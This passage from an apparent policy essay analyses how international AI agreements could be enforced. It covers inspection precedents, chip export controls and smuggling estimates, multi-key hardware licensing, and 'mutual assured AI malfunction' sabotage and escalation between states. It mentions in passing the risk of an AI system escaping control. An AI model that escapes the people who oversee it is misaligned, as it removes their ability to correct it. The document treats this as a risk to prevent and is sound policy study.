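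A refusal to cooperate can itself be evidence of a violation. In nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a country that blocks inspectors has something to hide. The same presumption in an AI agreement would save time, although a government might refuse only to protect military secrets.

### What earlier inspectors found

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows how badly an agreement can fail without verification. It has no inspectorate and relies on states to report on themselves. After joining, the Soviet Union kept a large weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to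 inspect the site. The full scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

This case supports the call for inspections, but it also suggests that whistleblowers may rarely come forward. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. Even if only 1,000 knew what the work was for, one such defection in about 15 years implies that each had roughly a one in 15,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 199 people would have only about a 1% chance of exposure each year, instead of 86%. Soviet citizens could rarely travel, and nobody had promised them asylum under the convention, so a modern whistleblower programme might work better. AI researchers who feared for their families would also have a stronger reason to speak. But a government that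 chose its staff carefully and watched them closely could probably keep a project secret for years.

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that states declared. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections at short notice, which a member cannot refuse, and the MIRI draft borrows this procedure. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments are reluctant to accuse each other formally, especially if the inspectors might find nothing. Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined the treaty.

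Inspectors have generally done better at monitoring declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. The 2015 deal gave inspectors much wider access, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits, which it continued to do for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors under an AI agreement would similarly need outside information to know where to look.

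Inspectors and intelligence services together gave early warning of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples which suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two suspicious sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea refused. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had more than 13 years of warning but did not prevent the test. If a country violating an AI agreement already had chips in a working data centre, other governments might have only a few weeks of warning.

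## Penalties and the denial of chips

After North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993, other governments tried talks, fuel shipments and financial pressure, but North Korea still built a bomb. Detecting a violation helps only if someone can then make the violator stop, or if fear of a penalty deters the violation beforehand. Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how often states need the threat of a penalty to keep their agreements.

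### Why states comply

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed most breaches on unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time that economic and social changes take. Because punishment does little about any of these, they thought sanctions largely unnecessary. The other parties to a treaty can do more by clarifying the rule, asking for regular reports, settling disputes and paying for help. Chayes and Chayes added that few treaties authorise sanctions and that states rarely use them even when they are allowed to.

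Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly avoid demanding treaties. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. If two countries agree to cut a tariff by one percentage point, neither gains much by cheating. If they agree to abolish tariffs that protect a large industry, each could gain a lot by cheating and will comply only if it expects to lose more from retaliation. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a demanding one without the threat of punishment.

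Both views fit some AI agreements. A government has little to gain by violating the Council of Europe's convention or the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents. If one failed to comply, the cause would probably be confusion over what counts as an incident, or a ministry without competent staff. A poor country that missed the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering its chips would probably do so for similar reasons, and money and training would help it more than sanctions.

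A cap on training compute is different, at least for the United States and China. The limit is a clear number, both governments have capable officials, and breaking it might bring a large advantage. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, winning the race was worth 100, keeping the agreement 50 and successful cheating 80. Suppose the others have an even chance of discovering the cheating, but only when it is too late for them to catch up. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to reduce the cheat's payoff by more than 60. It is hard to think of a trade sanction that would take away more than half of what a major power expects to gain from winning a race for superintelligence, and a winner might be able to ignore the sanction anyway. A company is much easier to deter, because a court can take its assets and imprison its managers.

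### What studies of treaties have found

The broadest statistical evidence supports Downs and his colleagues. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly did not.

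In those other fields, enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. They report that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have less effect. If this applies to AI, an agreement with excellent inspectors but no penalties might achieve little.

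The review's findings warrant caution for two reasons. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the review could include only those that somebody had evaluated statistically. This is easiest when many countries publish comparable figures every year, as they do for trade or child mortality. There is much less to count when a treaty is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, such as the ABM, INF and START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

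Hoffman and his colleagues converted every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance. A big study of a small effect can score higher than a small study of a big effect, so the averages do not measure how much difference treaties made. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a failure to find an effect can also mean the data were poor. They name the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty associated with the most harmful effects. Yet *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis that linked ratification to slightly higher measles vaccination, and notes that results for human rights treaties vary with the method of analysis.

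The finding about enforcement may also overstate how well penalties work, because states may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The review's category of enforcement may be broad too, since its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. The review is a good reason to doubt that a purely voluntary AI agreement would work, but it cannot show how severe penalties would have to be.

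Research on global health also gives reason to doubt voluntary rules. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months and four years after the code was adopted. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy. The study explains this with three conditions for success that Hoffman and Røttingen had proposed: participants must have an interest in complying, institutions must encourage compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups must press for action.

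### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentive to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 met all three conditions. Industrial countries wanted to protect the ozone layer, some chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They later banned imports of refrigerators and other goods that contained the chemicals. A country that needed refrigerants but did not make its own had good reason to join. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and a fund paid much of the cost.

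Barrett's ten-state example can show the effect of such a ban. As before, restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state 1. Now suppose that trade between any two states is worth 0.6 to each, and that parties refuse to trade with non-parties.

| Other states already in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
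| 7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Once seven states have joined, the others want to join too. A state that leaves when all ten are members gets a payoff of 3.6, compared with 9 without the trade ban. But when there are few members, the ban discourages joining, because a new member loses more trade with non-members than it keeps with members. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls.

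The ban must also be credible. When one state leaves, each of the other nine loses 0.6 by refusing to trade with it. In practice, parties had a reason to accept this loss, because production would otherwise have moved to the non-party and undone their work.

The treaty's later history supports both views of compliance. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, while foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, where local officials had also hidden air pollution. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell. It sacrificed little by doing so, since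 the banned factories mattered little to Chinese power or wealth.

An AI regime would have one advantage over the Montreal Protocol. Its trade ban could hurt a country without wide membership, because so few places make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea refused to supply a country, it could not replace them by trading with the other non-parties. But if one of the five stayed out, the ban might fail no matter how many other states had joined.

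AI is harder in other respects. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals at modest cost, but there is no safe substitute for being ahead in AI. A developer who breaks the rules might earn billions, and a government might expect military superiority. Customs officers could also recognise a refrigerator that contained a banned chemical. The parties to the treaty considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A drug or computer program designed by a forbidden AI model would be that kind of product, and a foreign customer could use the model itself over the internet without importing anything.

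### Sanctions and the power to answer them

General economic sanctions have a much weaker record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 and accepted only five as successes. Such counts probably understate the value of sanctions, because they miss many states that complied to avoid being sanctioned. Even so, the record gives little reason to expect that sanctions would make a determined government abandon a project it considered vital.

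A strong target can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States issued its "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms already on its lists. In October China announced new limits on exports of rare earths and magnets. After the two presidents met in South Korea, China suspended its limits and the United States suspended its rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. A major power caught breaking an AI agreement could negotiate an end to its penalties in the same way.

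Such dependence can last for years. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article critical of defence contractors, traces America's problem with Chinese supplies back to 2010, when China restricted rare earth exports to Japan. In a law for 2019, Congress told defence suppliers to stop using Chinese magnets and certain other materials. The suppliers' trade associations were still asking for delays in late 2026. China's need for foreign chips might last as long, even though Beijing is working hard to end it.

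### Chip controls and how much gets through

American export controls are the closest existing tool to a penalty for breaking an AI agreement. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licences. The controls are not a punishment for breaking an AI agreement, because China has not broken one, but they are a good test of whether other countries can keep chips from a large country whose companies want them.

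Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

Those 140,000 chips equal about 3.5% of the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023. Losing that many to smugglers would matter little to a policy meant to slow a rival down, but it would be serious for a treaty. If all the chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, 140,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and even 10,000 could do it in about ten months. Smugglers sell to many buyers, though, so a single project would be unlikely to get them all.

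Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to Greenberg Traurig (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. BIS restated the rule in May 2026 because of doubts about its enforcement. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had already acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. This figure and the smuggling estimate cover different routes but may overlap. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes years of companies finding workarounds and Washington closing them. It also reports that American prosecutors allege a Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba.

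Weak American enforcement has made this easier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to The New York Times, the case passed to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It did not put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, until 23 November 2026, after a scandal had made the case famous.

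American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip of the same generation as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such exports with case-by-case review. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

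According to Lau and her colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation chips to China. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason.

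China had by then largely refused the H200s, according to a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. A government that turns away chips is unlikely to give up an important AI project for fear of losing them. Chinese companies seem to value American chips more, since many have gone to great trouble to obtain them. A threat to deny chips may therefore influence the companies more than the government.

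### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid importing chips by renting them in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against this, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future supplies. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

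The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent because newer chips are faster. Someone using 750 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The American threshold could therefore hinder frontier training but would not enforce a limit as strict as MIRI's. A customer might also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, since the rule adds up computing power across sites only if they are linked.

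China's commerce ministry immediately accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January and that the dispute might affect their talks on AI safety. Xi nevertheless called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump two days after the ministry's statement.

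Congress may add more restrictions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200 for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, after negotiations with allies. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or check that they remained in their owners' stock.

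Enforcement costs the enforcing country money too. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for chips. When demand is lower, suppliers and their governments may be less willing to refuse a sale.

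### Can a rival's weapon become a shared rule?

Much of what these controls require would also help an international regime. Officials would need to know who owned each large group of chips, who was using it and whether it had moved. A supplier that already checks its customers for Chinese ownership could also check whether they have declared their data centres to inspectors. The MIRI draft would also deny chips to non-parties, and the November rule is a step towards doing that in third countries.

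But the present controls restrict companies according to where they are based, not how dangerous their work is. An American laboratory can train a model of any size, while even a careful Chinese one needs permission to rent chips. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to protect sensitive American technology and national security. China has no reason to help enforce such a rule and good reason to evade it. It also has more reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave any safety regime without one of its best means of enforcement.

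Frequent policy changes are another problem, because a penalty influences behaviour when the target knows which actions will trigger it and which will end it. Over two years, the United States planned and then abandoned worldwide licensing, allowed H200 sales, and then tightened the rules on renting chips. None of these changes depended on how safely China developed AI, so China could not have gained better access by being more careful.

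The Cold War had examples of both kinds of control. From 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. But after India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union, though still enemies, worked together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The group restricted exports that could help other countries build a bomb. Chip controls today resemble CoCom. To support a safety regime, they would have to become more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with China helping to set the rules and stop smugglers.

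The United States could offer China more chips in return, on condition that they went to monitored data centres. This would give China something to lose by cheating, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for poorer countries. But the United States would give up part of its lead, and China could use the chips freely if the agreement collapsed. The exchange would be much safer if the chips themselves could prevent forbidden work.

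### Chips that several parties must authorise

Some proposals would let each side shut down the other's AI chips. A secure processor attached to every AI chip would let the chip run only with a current licence, and each licence would need digital signatures from, say, both the American and Chinese governments. If one government suspected a violation, it would stop signing, and the other's chips would halt when their licences expired. Finke contrasts this with the usual kind of agreement, in which violations might lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council.

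Shared keys would make enforcement automatic. Work could continue only while the other states consented, so they would not have to act against a violator. Under an ordinary treaty, forbidden work continues until other states agree on a response, which a major power can veto or outlast. The penalty would also fall on the forbidden work itself and not on, for example, the violator's farmers or exporters.

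The length of the licences would determine how much damage a violator could do before its chips stopped. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed performs about 3.4×10^24 operations a day. After the other side had stopped signing, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations with a 30-day licence, or less than a quarter of that run with a seven-day licence. Only a licence shorter than about seven hours would keep it below 10^24, but any breakdown in communication could then shut down every data centre covered by the agreement.

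A government could also abuse its key. If the licences covered all uses of AI chips, either country could halt the other's banking or hospital systems during a dispute over Taiwan. Negotiators could limit the licences to large training runs, but the processor would then have to distinguish those runs reliably from ordinary work, which is harder than switching a chip off.

Aarne and Petrie write that to rely on such chips, governments would first need to trust the design. Commercial security features are a poor basis for that trust because manufacturers hurry new chips to market and plan for attackers less powerful than governments. Publishing the design would help, but a spy agency might still hide a weakness that looks like an innocent choice. Observers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency did this with two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest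 that rivals design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other.

If the blocs cannot work together, each could make its own security processor, and every chip would carry both. The chip would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from, for example, 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which they think would be acceptable. Both sides would still need to trust the case around the processors, perhaps with one country's case placed inside the other's.

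Inspectors would then have to watch the factories. They would send chips to randomly chosen laboratories for testing and take apart a small sample of them. If they examined one chip in 1,000 and a cheat had altered 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be about 10%. These checks could protect fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but would offer almost no protection against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, someone might extract a powerful model through a single compromised device.

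The parties would also need a register of relevant chips, chip factories and data centres, and a way to deal with powerful chips that have no secure processor. Aarne and Petrie think small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain available to criminals, but that the system could still govern the most powerful models. The system would be useful against a major power or a large company, but it would not stop a small group from misusing a model it had downloaded.

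Such chips are years away, and building trust in them may take longer than engineering them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. Eastland reports that at the end of November 2026 the company said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American government audits. This might reduce smuggling, but it is likely to confirm China's fears about American chips. A system that only Washington controls could make Beijing more reluctant to accept one in which China also holds a key.

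### Who can be penalised

States and companies that depend on foreign chips are the easiest to penalise. In November 2026, shortly before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or put companies on the Entity List. A country that earns money from data centres but makes no advanced chips has strong reasons to cooperate, as does a company that needs a new generation of chips every year or two.

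Refusing new chips does little to a violator that already has enough, so it is better at keeping a country from reaching the frontier than at stopping one that has reached it. When BIS restated its licence rule in May 2026, it neither made data centres stop using chips they already had nor cut off servicing of their servers. A violator with a working data centre might need only three months to complete a forbidden run, and a ban on further deliveries would not slow it down.

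China lies between these cases. Its chipmakers still trail far behind and depend partly on foreign equipment. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. If suppliers refused to sell or service chipmaking machines, they could slow China's production as well as its imports. But China already has a large stock of chips, makes some of its own, and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. Denial would have less effect as China's own supply chain improved, so a regime that relied on this penalty would be strongest against China at the start.

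The United States is even harder to penalise. Its companies depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. These suppliers could cut it off in principle, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML uses American technology that Washington can restrict. China could withhold rare earths, which would hurt American industry, but chips already in American data centres would keep running.

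## Sabotage and force

A violator that already has enough chips can continue its project even if suppliers cut it off. If sanctions also fail, the other states must accept the violation, bargain over it or disable the project themselves. Arms agreements often leave that last option unstated. The MIRI draft includes it explicitly because, as Scher and colleagues explain, the threat is central to making the agreement work.

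### What the MIRI draft allows

If an accused state's explanation does not settle a complaint, the Executive Council can take up the case. If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on the project, seizing chips, and military strikes on hardware or buildings. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

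A party may act alone, without waiting for the Council, on credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the agreement is building superintelligence or is about to. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use it to take territory or change a government. It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. In the version of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council has fifteen seats, and a majority could reach such a finding over either power's objection.

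The draft bases all this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments do not accept that this right covers a danger that is still developing. Parties could waive this objection among themselves, but a non-party could still raise it.

A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such demanding withdrawal terms. A coalition might impose these terms on a small country, but nobody could impose them on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention that these powers could place important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

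### The case for limited force

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, makes the same case at more length on its website. It argues that governments that understand superintelligence will keep to a treaty against building it out of fear for their own lives, so force is meant for a government that does not understand it. That government's leader might think, for example, that AI has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Even that leader, the book argues, would probably not try to build superintelligence if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear that they would treat the attempt as a threat to their survival. If a limited strike led to war, the book holds that saving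 humanity would justify the war.

The argument for force depends mostly on how many people could die. A strike that is certain to stop a project but starts a war that kills ten million people still saves lives on average if the project had more than about a one in 800 chance of killing all eight billion. If the target has nuclear weapons, and the same strike has an even chance of starting a war that kills four billion, the project would need to have more than a 25% chance of killing everyone. A government can therefore consider force justified against a weak state but reckless against a nuclear-armed one, even if it thinks their projects are equally dangerous.

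### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to apply force between strong states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival build a system that could dominate it. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and because each expects this, neither tries to build one. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

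A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a power instead acts before its rival has finished its AI project. It begins with espionage and covert sabotage. If these fail, it escalates to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM can exist without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents it both as a forecast of what states will do anyway and as something they should manage by discussing which projects they would attack, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also think states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual sabotage may be the default, but adds that it would be stable only if each side could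 see enough of the other's work and reliably disrupt it.

### Can a rival see the project?

A government that wants to deter certain projects has to specify which ones and be able to recognise them. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at what he calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, each generation designing the next. He considers this the most likely way for one country to leap ahead.

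David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this line comes late and is unclear. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so a rival may never be able to identify the day they crossed it. A model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict by how much. If a recursion took only days or weeks, foreign spies would hardly have time to confirm it. MAIM's proponents would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a rival would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

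Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that the most visible signs can mislead. An intelligence service that sees China stockpiling chips might infer a secret project when the chips are for a national cloud service. It might also miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials because its developers had needed much less hardware than their American competitors. Information detailed enough for a spy to judge a rival's progress is usually also enough to copy it.

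Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company's research had become fully automated, whereas both would recognise a national blackout.

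Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. The MIRI draft follows this approach. But governments may be unwilling to use force over such an early line, even if they can easily see when it is crossed. Companies passed the draft's training limit years ago without disaster, so a president would struggle to justify an airstrike over a run of that size.

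### Does sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are very vulnerable. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could reduce some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would put into research.

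Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model as they go, so after an attack they can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s lost 11% of its chips at the start of a ten-month training run, the run would take about five weeks longer. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

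In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that sabotage does not have to destroy anything, since stealing a rival's model also closes the gap. This is true in a race for dominance, but theft offers no protection against an AI system that escapes control, because two countries would then have the dangerous model instead of one.

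Successfully protecting the data centres could make things worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Sabotage that merely returns a cheat to where it started is a poor deterrent. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND observe that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement was worth 50 and racing alone 80. Suppose rivals stop the project with probability *s*, and the cheat then has 50 minus some further loss *k*, such as its wasted investment or additional punishment. Cheating does not pay if

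80(1 − *s*) + (50 − *k*)*s* < 50, or *k* > 30(1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Further loss needed to deter the cheat |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 3.3 |
| 50% | More than 30 |
| 20% | More than 120 |

If sabotage nearly always works, the prospect of a wasted investment may be enough to deter a country. If it works one time in five, the threatened loss has to exceed the whole value of winning the race, which means threatening the country and not just its data centres. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without calculating it. Strategists call the threat to make the investment fail deterrence by denial and the threat against the country deterrence by punishment, and they generally consider punishment more likely to escalate.

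A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. To risk an attack, China's leaders would have to prefer that risk to the risk of American domination, and be confident that domination was coming. Most people still regard training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney also describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation against any attack. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

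Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to change their attitudes once they understand what superintelligence could do, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and need little encouragement to prepare attacks on data centres. Even a state that raced regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, and other states would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a rival, but that is a weaker claim than that neither side would race to build superintelligence.

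### Would the fighting stay limited?

An escalation ladder gives each side a chance to stop before the next step, but only if both have time to think. Arnold describes how fear could deprive them of that time. If each power expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

Fear of domination can also lower the standard of proof for a strike. A government that considers domination ten times as bad as the consequences of a strike would gain on average by striking whenever it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. If it acts on suspicions only slightly stronger than that, nearly nine in ten of its strikes will hit projects that posed no threat.

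*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a crisis might skip the milder steps of escalation, and notes that nobody has settled whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported a war effort. Advanced AI may also make it impossible to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because sabotage can wreck a project even if nobody knows who did it. But the victim may then blame and attack the wrong country.

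They also answer more broadly that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone plans for them. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war to certain domination, and agreed red lines and inspections would make war less likely. They describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, because a state that knows its project is vulnerable has a reason to negotiate. This fits the history of arms control fairly well, though the superpowers went through the Cuban missile crisis before their main treaties.

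### North Korea

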